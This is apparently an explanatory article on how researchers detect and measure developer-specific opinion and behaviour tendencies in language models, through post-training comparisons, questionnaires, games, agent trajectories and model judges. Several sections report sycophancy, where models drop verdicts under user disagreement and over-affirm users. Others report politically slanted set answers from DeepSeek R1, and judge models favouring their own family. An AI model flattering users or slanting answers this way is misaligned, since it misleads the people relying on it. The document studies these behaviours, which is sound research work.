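# Measuring a developer's house views across model families and checkpoints

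## What a developer's house view is, and what would count as evidence of one

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. People also ask assistants contested questions, such as whether a tax is fair, whether a friend behaved badly, or how far to trust an official account. The answers differ from model to model, and some of the differences appear to correlate with the *developer*, the organisation that trained and released the model.

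A *developer signature* is a tendency that one developer's models share more than other developers' models do, whatever its cause. A *house view* is a developer signature in opinions, values or judgement that results from the developer's own training choices, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. A good test and enough models can establish a signature, but showing that it is a house view also requires an argument about its cause, which is harder.

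### Where a developer's choices enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a *base model*, which continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. Each developer decides which sources to include or filter out, but developers draw on much of the same raw text, so a slant in it can reach several developers' models. A study in *Nature* of Chinese state-coordinated media in training data found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%, as reported by Fortune (2026).

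*Post-training* is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Hired writers following the developer's guidelines write some of those responses, and other models generate many of the rest. These responses establish, often incidentally, whether a good answer to a question about abortion takes a side. In *preference optimization*, which comes next, human raters or a judging model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which an automatic score rewards some of the model's answers.

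These stages do not seem to matter equally. *Value Drifts* (2025) found in its experiments that SFT set most of a model's final value profile and that later preference optimization on widely used datasets changed it little, though preference data with a deliberately widened gap in values could override the effect of SFT. A lopsided set of examples may also have a disproportionately large effect, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that post-training amplified imbalances of opinion in the training text.

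A base model may already carry choices about how an assistant should behave, so the line between base and assistant is less clear than this sequence suggests. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. They measured how much more often a model dropped a moral verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when instruction-style data entered the training data. This happened before the base model was finished.

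A developer's earlier models also help to train its later ones. In its 2026 post on a new constitution for Claude (a written statement of the values the company wants its models to have), Anthropic describes Claude generating and ranking possible responses for use in training future versions. This kind of training can pass on accidental traits as well as intended ones. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins. The habit spread to conversations without that personality, and the company later found many goblin examples in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

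The *system prompt* comes last. It is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message in each conversation. OpenAI used a system prompt instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding product. A developer may also run separate filters over the model's inputs and outputs. Neither the prompt nor the filters change the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that, for a closed model, an outsider cannot readily tell a filter from something the model learned.

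### Four things that are easy to confuse

A developer's average can reflect a quirk of one model rather than a house view. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on forced-choice items, in which the model fills a blank with one of five graded options. One scale measured false balance, the habit of treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Meta had the worst average, but one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 2.23 on the five-point scale, while Meta's other two models scored 1.44 and 1.34. The 1.34 was better than the score of every Anthropic model in the study. Without Llama-3.1-8B, Meta moves from fifth place to third.

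Anthropic's three models in the same study came from different generations and price tiers, but their false-balance scores were all between 1.40 and 1.45. Across 14 scales that each measured a defined failing, such as deferring to the user's authority, Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest score on 13. These results show a developer signature, but Bosnjakovic makes no causal claim about it because "organization" combines the pretraining text, the architecture, the post-training and the system configuration. The signature does not extend to political lean, since the developers fell into no consistent order on scales with no correct end. Such consistency may not be typical, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models from one provider can differ from each other.

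Flattery is a trait of nearly all current assistants. On personal-advice questions, Cheng et al. (2026) found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than crowdsourced human responses did, and Stanford University (2026) reports that every model tested leaned that way. Someone who tested only one company's models would find the flattery and might attribute it to that company.

Researchers disagree about how much assistants have in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and reported strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests across developers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that two answers to the same prompt can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so assistants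 from different developers probably do give similar answers, but less so than the 2025 paper reported.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, is the nearest thing to a clear case of a house view. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it skips its usual reasoning and returns a set statement that Taiwan has always belonged to China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call this "local" censorship, meaning that the target model withholds or slants an answer where a reference set of other models does not. "Global" censorship covers what all the models refuse, such as requests for instructions for making explosives. The team found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political topics, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves. After screening out such prompts,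 the team still had about 10,030 that triggered R1's censorship, and R1 answered 97.3% of these with the set positive statement instead of an outright refusal.

Even in this case, all three screening models came from American developers, so the test could not separate DeepSeek from Chinese developers in general. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rate was about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the models from outside China. Pan and Xu suspect regulation, but caution that their study is observational and does not establish the cause. If they are right, the causal half of the definition still holds, because each company made its own training choices to comply.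 The "signature" half is weaker, because rivals under the same law behave similarly, and only the amount and manner of refusal would be distinctive to DeepSeek.

The fondness for goblins came from OpenAI's own training, but it is not a house view because it is not an opinion. State-media phrasing can carry opinions, but if it comes from web text that every developer uses, it is not a house view unless one developer filtered it out and the others did not.

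### The question as a counterfactual

The causal question is how this model would answer if another team had post-trained the same base. If its answers would be much the same, the tendency came from the base or from something every team does; otherwise, it came from the original team's post-training. Researchers can't observe this alternative for a released model, so they look for comparisons that come close to it.

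Sometimes another developer has already built an assistant on the same base model. Meta released the Llama-3.1 8B base and its own assistant built on it, and Nous Research built Hermes-3 on the same base. In one of Huang and Cai's test items, a narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend *because* the friend is deathly allergic. The researchers wrote a verdict into the conversation as the assistant's own, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Hermes-3 dropped the verdict with probability 0.12 after the neutral remark and 0.94 after the disagreement. For Meta's assistant, the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.60. Both assistants started from the same base, so the base cannot explain why disagreement had a larger effect on Hermes-3.

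Researchers can also create a training difference themselves as a substitute for the difference between developers. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on either political text from Wikipedia or matching text from Grokipedia, and changed nothing else. The Wikipedia version adopted left-leaning users' positions more often than right-leaning users' positions, by 13.1 percentage points. For the Grokipedia version, the difference was −1.2 points. Changing the text alone can therefore shift this kind of political tendency, though the difference between two encyclopaedias is much simpler than the difference between two companies' post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applies the idea more fully through cross-tuning, which trains each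 of two base models on each of two instruction datasets.

The search company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by post-training DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship. This experiment is similar but differs in starting from the finished R1. Its success would show that later training can remove the tendency, but not how R1 acquired it.

The counterfactual could also miss a house view that comes from pretraining. A developer that selected its pretraining text with a political purpose would have a house view by the definition above, and that view could survive any change of post-training team.

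### An additive model

It helps to write the possible sources of a score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \mu + b + d + g + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the level common to all assistants, $b$ is the effect of the base model, $d$ is the effect of the developer's post-training, $g$ is the effect of the model's generation (its major version, and so roughly its date), and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Noise includes the effects of the test's wording and of the random seed used in training, since the same recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model. Itzhak and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of a gap between two models only if the gap was clearly larger than a change of seed could produce.

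Now take one model from each of two developers and score its support for a wealth tax from 0 to 100. All the numbers here are invented. Developer B's model scores 50, with every term except $\mu$ at zero. Developer A's model scores 62. At least four stories fit:

| What happened at developer A | $\mu$ | $b$ | $d$ | $g$ | $\varepsilon$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training pushed support up | 50 | 0 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
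| The base already leaned that way | 50 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| The model is newer, and the run was lucky | 50 | 0 | 0 | +8 | +4 | 62 |
| Post-training pushed *against* the base | 50 | +20 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 62 |

The 12-point gap is the same in every row, but in the last row A's team worked against the house view a reader would attribute to it. Asking the two models more questions about the tax does not help, because that reduces only the noise that comes from the test.

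Having a third team post-train A's base at the same date would help distinguish the four stories. If that team had no slant of its own ($d = 0$), and we ignore chance variation between runs, the expected scores under the four stories would be 50, 62, 58 and 70. In practice the third team will have some slant too, so the comparison gives only the difference between the two teams' effects.

The sum is a simplification because it assumes that a given post-training procedure shifts every base model by the same amount. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that models with similar preferences can respond differently to the same kind of intervention. An average can also hide differences, since two models with equal scores may change their answers on entirely different questions.

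### Three comparisons and what each leaves bundled

Researchers mostly rely on three comparisons to pull the terms apart.

| Comparison | Holds fixed | Varies | Still bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base against its post-trained version | Pretraining text, architecture, starting weights | All of post-training | The developer's own effect with the shift common to all assistants; SFT with preference optimization; a change of opinion with a new ability to answer questions |
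| One generation against the next | The developer, and often some of its guidelines and reused data | Base, post-training data, methods, often size | New base with new post-training; the developer's change with an industry-wide trend |
| Same base, different teams | The base weights | Each team's data, methods and amount of training | Data with method; a team's own choices with whatever it copied from other models; one team's effect with the other's |

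The first row needs more than one developer because a change seen in one developer's model may also occur in others. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured how often models gave neutral answers to political questions before and after instruction tuning. The share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Meta's Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen. The average rise was about 14 points, which leaves only about 5 of Gemma's 19 points as specific to Google, and with one model per developer even those 5 could be noise. The evidence for a developer-specific term is stronger when instruction tuning moves developers' models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), which tested conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences, it moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards allowing the preference, and moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm.

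Base models are also hard to test. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Any change from that starting point combines a change in the model's politics with its learning to respond to the question.

The problem with the second row is that different developers' models tend to change in the same direction. Bosnjakovic compared successive major versions at four developers, and the newer model scored lower on the failings in 26 of 30 comparisons. A drop between two versions of Claude may therefore have little to do with Anthropic in particular.

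The evidence in the third row comes closest to the counterfactual, but it is the hardest to obtain for the models people most want to know about, because it requires a base model that outsiders can download and train. Meta, Alibaba and the makers of OLMo have released such models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models of their flagship assistants.

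## Eliciting and scoring a tendency so that models can be compared

Any comparison needs a score for each model, and the test used to produce it can itself create a difference between developers. Researchers can get a score in four main ways: give the model a questionnaire about itself, make it choose between fixed options, examine records of what it did during tasks, or let it answer freely and have another model classify the answer.

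### Questionnaires

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of AI personality use questionnaires written for people. A common one, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements cover openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the score for each trait is the average of its items. Some items are scored in reverse, so a respondent who agrees with everything does not score high on every trait.

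Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how steady such scores are in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used their PERSIST framework to ask models the questions in 250 random orders and with 100 paraphrases of each, and collected over 2 million responses. They asked the questions one at a time, usually keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so changing the order also changed what the model had already said about itself by each question.

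Larger models gave steadier answers, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Having the model reason before answering usually made answers vary more. Rewriting items to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make answers steadier.

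Each trait has about nine items. If every item varied independently by 0.3, a trait score from one run would vary by about 0.1, and the gap between two models by about 0.14. The noise would be larger if the items rose and fell together. Many published differences between models are no bigger than 0.14. On Bosnjakovic's false-balance scale, for example, Anthropic's three models were within 0.05 of each other. Averaging over 250 orders would remove most of this noise, so the result is mainly an argument against relying on single runs. However, averaging does not show which wording gives the right score, and the paraphrases are only a sample of possible wordings.

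PERSIST invalidated a whole run if any answer in it was unusable. This keeps unusable answers out of the data, but a model that often declines to describe itself is then scored only on the runs in which it never declined. If a developer trains its models to decline such questions, the scores leave out part of that developer's signature.

### Choices between fixed options

In a forced-choice test, the researcher describes a situation and gives a closed list of options. The score is the share of times the model picks each option, or the average of grades attached to the options, as in Bosnjakovic's study. No judge has to interpret the answer. However, the list may leave out what the model would have said unprompted, and a model that favours whichever option comes first will look supportive if "support" always comes first. Shuffling the options corrects for their order but not for the wording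 of the situation.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. Five models, each from a different developer, played a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they did not pay in. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that the players know. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. When the probability is zero, paying anything loses money.

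The models behaved very differently when copies of the same model filled all six seats. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 2 in every round in 99.7% of seats. Grok 4.20 usually paid far more than its share. Qwen3-235B paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and then almost always paid nothing in the last, so its groups missed the target in 108 of 110 games.

The team then changed the prompt but kept the rules. One version deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, including "an average of 2 per player per round". The table gives the share of seats that showed each model's habit, with games at 10% and 90% risk combined.

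| Prompt | Qwen3-235B pays 0 in the last round | Grok 4.20 pays 4 in every round | GPT-5.6 Luna pays 2 in every round | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite pays 2 in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 54% | 75% | 99% |
| Original, run again | 92% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| No equal-split hint | 41% | 99% | 58% | 98% |
| Rewording 1 | 57% | 26% | 71% | 97% |
| Rewording 2 | 100% | 0% | 63% | 99% |
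| Neutral wording | 93% | 93% | 33% | 99% |
| Neutral wording, with the goal of maximising one's own payoff | 100% | 49% | 32% | 73% |

Rerunning the original prompt moved the figures by at most 9 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Removing the hint lowered Qwen's figure by 56 points, from nearly every seat to a minority of them, so a researcher who used only one of these prompts would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which it was. Gemini's habit is much better evidence of a stable tendency because it persisted through every change except the one to the stated goal.

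Average contributions were usually steadier than these patterns. The two rewordings moved the averages of the four models other than Grok by no more than 1 unit, but removing the hint raised Qwen's average from 18.4 to 34.7 units.

The same experiment shows that a model's answers about a choice can differ from the choice it makes. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked which of two strategies would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. The correct answer depends on the risk, and these models changed their answers accordingly, but the seats that answered paid almost the same amount at 10% risk (20.1 units) as at 90% (20.3). The models were not necessarily inconsistent, since a very risk-averse player could give those answers and still pay, but their answers would have been a poor guide to their play.

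### Records of agents at work

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The *harness* is the software that gives the agent its instructions and tools, and a *trajectory* is the record of the agent's steps. Trajectories show what a model does when nobody is asking about its character, but they depend on the task and the harness as well as on the model.

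Zhao and colleagues built a method called A-B-D (for "agent behavioral data") to separate these influences. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks and kept 213,796 after removing incomplete, very short and otherwise unsuitable records. They then kept only models that appeared in at least two kinds of task, and sampled at most 30 trajectories from each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

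The team measured 318 features of these trajectories. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the actions in each step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on, and 211 of the features measure how often each kind of action occurs, when, and in what combinations. The other 107 came from a program that counts words in categories such as "we", negations and expressions of certainty.

The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model to each feature, which estimates the effects of task and harness together with a separate term for each language model:

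$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature's value in trajectory $i$, $\mu$ is a baseline, $\alpha$ is the effect of the task, $\beta$ is the effect of the harness, $\gamma$ is the effect of the language model and $e$ is everything else. The team subtracted the estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from each value and added back their average to keep the feature's overall mean the same. If one harness raises every agent's share of steps that include planning by 10 percentage points, the adjustment removes that increase.

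The $\gamma$ term matters even though the team does not subtract it. Without it, a harness that mostly ran one talkative model would seem to make agents talkative, and the adjustment would remove part of the trait under study. The team also dropped harnesses that ran only one model, because the harness effect cannot be separated from the model effect in those cases. The equation still assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. That assumption may fail for the models of interest if their developer trained them to work in a particular harness.

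A feature then had to pass three filters:

- **Stability within a task.** The team randomly split each model's trajectories on a task into halves and correlated the two sets of averages across all models and tasks. Since each half contains less data than the whole, they corrected the correlation $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$ and required at least 0.7, a conventional minimum for reliability. A raw correlation of 0.54 is enough to pass. This left 179 of the 318 features.
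- **Consistency across tasks.** They correlated the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, and required a mean correlation of at least 0.3 over all pairs of tasks. Correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed that. This left 118 features.
- **Differences between models.** They required an intraclass correlation of at least 0.10, which left 79 features.

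The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of a feature's variance that lies between models, as opposed to between runs of the same model:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose a researcher runs each of three models three times and records the percentage of steps in which the agent states a plan. These invented figures show two possible outcomes.

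| Model | Steady runs | Erratic runs | Mean in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 |
| B | 30, 40, 50 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |

The three means have a variance of 100 in both cases, and a chart of them would look the same. With steady runs, the variance within each model is also 100, so chance alone would give means of three runs a variance of 100/3, or about 33. That leaves 67 for real differences between the models, and the ICC is 67/(67 + 100) = 0.40. With erratic runs, the variance within each model is 400, so chance alone would give the means a variance of about 133. That is more than the 100 observed, so the estimated ICC is zero.

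In A-B-D, the highest ICC was 0.49, for use of the word "we". The share of actions labelled as planning had an ICC of 0.24, so about three quarters of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model. With only a handful of runs, two models could easily be ranked in the wrong order. An ICC calculated this way also shows only that models differ, and they could differ just as much if each developer's models were a random mixture.

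The team used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, to reduce the 79 features to six factors. An agent scores high on the "planful" factor if it states what it will do next at almost every step. Newer models were more planful (the correlation with release date was 0.42), so a developer whose models in the sample were newer would look more planful even if its training was typical. Of OpenAI's 18 models in the study, 15 scored below average on planfulness, but two of the three exceptions were its newest, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

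### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with the models' own answers to the Big Five Inventory. Extraversion should correlate with the "energetic" factor, which is high when an agent narrates its own checking with remarks such as "Great, I can see". The correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.58). The strongest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between conscientiousness and planfulness. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30.

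This is less decisive than it looks. The reported correlations and p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives the extraversion result a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.31, just wide enough to include the figure for people. The instability that PERSIST found would also push any correlation towards zero. Cheerful remarks during a coding task are also a narrow test of extraversion.

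On its own, a difference between two developers' questionnaire scores is evidence of how their models describe themselves, but only weak evidence of how those models would treat a user. Trajectories can't provide the missing evidence for most house views, because an agent fixing software rarely has occasion to reveal a position on immigration. To learn a model's position, researchers need to ask about immigration and read the answers.

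### Free answers and the models that judge them

In a free-answer test, the model answers an open question in its own words. The question is often worded as a user might ask it. A judge model then classifies the *stance* of the response as support, neutral or oppose, and the score is the share of responses with each stance. This is the closest of the four methods to ordinary use, but it depends heavily on the judge. Judging errors that affect all developers equally may leave the comparison intact, but errors that favour one developer can look just like a signature.

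*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists known biases in judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, a certain sentiment and the judge's own output. A preference for answers from the judge's own model family is the most dangerous here, and it is easy to measure wrongly.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge which of two answers was better. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model than the judge.

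The right way to measure a judge's bias toward its own model family is to compare its score for that family's answers with other judges' scores for the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three judges gave them 0.421. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 0.076. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's score for its own family with its average score for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest, so on that measure the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (0.620 against 0.460) and the Yi judge looks fair (0.497 against 0.501).

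Measured this way, judges from all four families favoured text from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since that text was more predictable to them and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The team does not claim that this proves the cause.

The bias is not universal. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that they favored the related model in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Researchers therefore need to measure the bias of the judge they use.

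*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found in a medical evaluation that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

In all of these experiments, judges assessed which answer was better, so the results do not show that judges also misread the stance of a related model's answer. This is plausible, since a judge may rate a mildly slanted answer as neutral if its own answers have the same slant. Researchers can check by giving the same answers to judges from several developers and seeing whether each judge rates its own developer's answers as neutral more often than the other judges do.

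A-B-D needs a similar check, because its annotator was an OpenAI model and one of the 80 models. The finding that OpenAI's models show low planfulness depends on that annotator's labels. If the annotator recognises plans less readily in OpenAI's style of writing than in other styles, part of the result is an artefact. The features based on word counts are not affected by this possible bias.

### Test items written by a model

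Many studies also use a model to write or reword the questions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes a test set that favours the model that wrote it from an evaluator that favours its own output, and warns that the two biases can compound when one model both writes the test and scores it. In studies of opinion, the question writer's influence could be subtler. The model that writes a question selects which arguments to mention and which terms to use as neutral, and a model from the same developer may treat the same terms as neutral. PERSIST took its paraphrases from Qwen3-235B, one of the models it tested, though two of the researchers checked and improved them.

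Comparing a model's scores on its own items with its scores on another model's items is not enough, because one set may be harder. *Silencer* (2025) therefore measures each model's performance relative to a set of reference models that take the same test. The same approach works for opinions. If Claude seems more supportive of a policy on items that Claude wrote, and the other models also become more supportive on those items, then the items are slanted but do not favour Claude in particular.

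### Checks on judges and runs

Using several judges helps only if the panel is balanced. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons relative to a panel with equal weight for each family. A panel of three judges from one developer could repeat the same bias three times. It is safer to leave out the judge from the developer whose answers are under review, though each developer is then scored by a slightly different panel.

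Swapping the order of the answers is essential when a judge compares two. In the same study, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. A judge choosing at random would reverse about half the time, so the excess shows that judges were partly following position. The team counted each reversed pair as a tie, which cancels the position bias but discards any real preference in those pairs.

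Human labels provide a standard outside the models, but a limited one. Agreement is usually measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two people whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on 66.5% of items, for a kappa of 0.48. In A-B-D, one person labelled 56 steps, and the pooled kappa between that person and the annotator was only 0.30. For planning, kappa was 0.22, and the annotator found planning in 22 steps while the person found it in 11. If the annotator over-labelled at the same rate for every model, the ranking would stay mostly unchanged, but 56 steps from eight trajectories are far too few to show whether the rate differed between developers.

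Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Huynh and colleagues found that ten games at that setting still produced 5.5 different sequences of play on average, compared with 6.6 at the normal setting. They counted each game, rather than each player, as one observation because the six players in a game see the same history and influence each other. Treating the 60 players in ten games as independent would make the estimates look more precise than they are. The same applies to 60 paraphrases of one question about a wealth tax, which show how a model answers that question but provide little evidence of its views on taxation in general.

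## Testing whether one developer's models resemble each other

A developer has a signature on a scale only if its models score more like each other than like other developers' models. Bosnjakovic's study looked for this pattern on many scales at once. Its weaknesses matter because most comparisons between developers share them.

### Ranking developers on 18 scales

Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI between February and June 2026. Several language models wrote the test items, and other models screened out the poor ones. Each item is a passage of two to four sentences with four blanks. One blank, with the five graded options, bears on the trait. The other three are decoys with unrelated options, meant to make the item's purpose harder to guess. The software shuffled the options, and each model answered each item once at temperature zero. Each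 scale had between 118 and 258 items.

On 14 of the 18 scales, one end counts as a failing. These failings include overconfidence, false balance, defensiveness about AI consciousness and five forms of sycophancy (undue deference to someone's authority, beliefs or feelings). The other four scales have no correct end. They measure a model's leanings on economic inequality, the future of humans and AI, existing institutions, and Donald Trump's conduct as president.

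Bosnjakovic pooled each developer's answers on each scale, then compared every pair of developers using two criteria. The difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of pairs on that scale, and *Cohen's d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the answers, had to be at least 0.2. Of 230 comparisons, 79 met both criteria. On deference to authority, for example, Mistral averaged 1.94 on the five-point scale and Anthropic 1.59, for a d of 0.48. The largest d in the study, 0.77, was between Meta and OpenAI on defensiveness about AI consciousness. No pair met both criteria on overconfidence, on Trump, or on smoothing over a conflict at the expense of the truth.

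The 79 pairs show that developers' averages often differ, but not whether the same developers do well throughout. To test that, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with models in every run, from 1 (least of the failing) to 5, on each of the 14 scales. *Kendall's W* measures how far such rankings agree. It is 1 if every scale gives the same order, and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. The calculation starts from the sum of each developer's ranks:

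| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 14 ranks | 23 | 32 | 39 | 53 | 63 |
| Distance from the average of 42 | −19 | −10 | −3 | +11 | +21 |
| Distance squared | 361 | 100 | 9 | 121 | 441 |

The squared distances add up to 1,032. If all 14 scales agreed perfectly, the rank sums would be 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70, and the squared distances would add up to 1,960. W is the ratio of the two:

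$$W = \frac{1032}{1960} = 0.527$$

To get a p-value, multiply W by the number of scales and by one less than the number of developers:

$$\chi^2 = 14 \times 4 \times 0.527 = 29.5$$

If each scale put the developers in a random order, this statistic would average 4, which corresponds to a W of 0.07. A value of 29.5 or more would occur about six times in a million.

By contrast, the three lean scales with complete data showed no sign of a consistent order (W = 0.289, p = 0.48).

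Bosnjakovic also tested whether the developers' order depended on the scale's direction. A second version of the false-balance scale reversed the poles and used newly written items, and all five developers kept their positions. This makes it unlikely that some developers' models simply choose options at one end. Removing the decoys changed GPT-5's average by 0.009, so the decoys probably had little effect on average scores.

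### What the ranking can support

Some of the 14 scales overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Five measure sycophancy and account for 35 of the 79 passing pairs. False balance counts twice because its reversed version is also one of the 14. Meta's position also depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, the small model whose false-balance score was far from those of Meta's other models. Without it, Meta also moves from last to third on emotional sycophancy, but remains last on moral sycophancy, emotional calibration and defensiveness about consciousness.

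The published ranks are enough to recompute W with the related scales merged and with Meta left out:

| Version of the test | Scales | Developers | W | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 14 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.000006 |
| Sycophancy merged into one scale, false balance into another | 9 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Without Meta | 14 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.0005 |
| Merged scales, without Meta | 9 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

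The agreement gets weaker but does not disappear. Ranks also don't show the size of a difference. On conflict de-escalation, the five developers' averages all fell between 2.22 and 2.29, yet that scale counts as much as moral sycophancy, where Meta scored 2.03 and Anthropic 1.48. This makes Anthropic look less consistent, because conflict de-escalation is the only scale where it didn't rank first or second.

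A deeper problem is that W can be high even when developers have no signature. Suppose a teacher divides 15 students into five teams at random and gives them 14 exams. The team that happened to get the strongest students will come near the top on most exams, so W will be high even though teammates have nothing special in common. Likewise, a high W for developers shows that their *line-ups* (the sets of models that represent them) differ consistently, but not that models from the same developer are alike.

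The line-ups were not matched. Anthropic's included a flagship model, while Google's consisted mostly of its cheaper Flash models and one open-weight model, with a Pro model on only two scales. Bosnjakovic argues that this limits how representative the line-ups are but does not undermine the concordance result, which holds across many scales. That argument is not fully convincing, because a weaker line-up could do worse on all of the scales at once. However, Anthropic's flagship beat its small Haiku model on only four of eight scales, which is some evidence against this explanation.

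Bosnjakovic kept Llama-3.1-8B in the analysis because a company that relies on Meta's models might well use such a model for cheap, high-volume work. That makes sense for a company choosing a supplier, but it is hard to tell how Meta's training affects its models from an average of one small, old model and two larger ones.

A more direct test compares the spread between developers' averages with the spread among each developer's own models. Bosnjakovic reports that the two are of similar size, with a ratio ranging from 0.84 on false balance to 2.09 on moral sycophancy. If developers made no difference, the ratio would be about 0.6 rather than 1, because averaging three models removes much of their individual variation. The false-balance figure is only slightly above 0.6, and chance could easily explain it. The moral sycophancy figure is more than three times as high as expected, which makes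 it some of the study's better evidence for signatures.

Bosnjakovic concludes from the lean scales that developers differ consistently in avoiding failings but not in ideology. With only three scales, though, even a W of 0.527 would not be statistically significant (p = 0.18).

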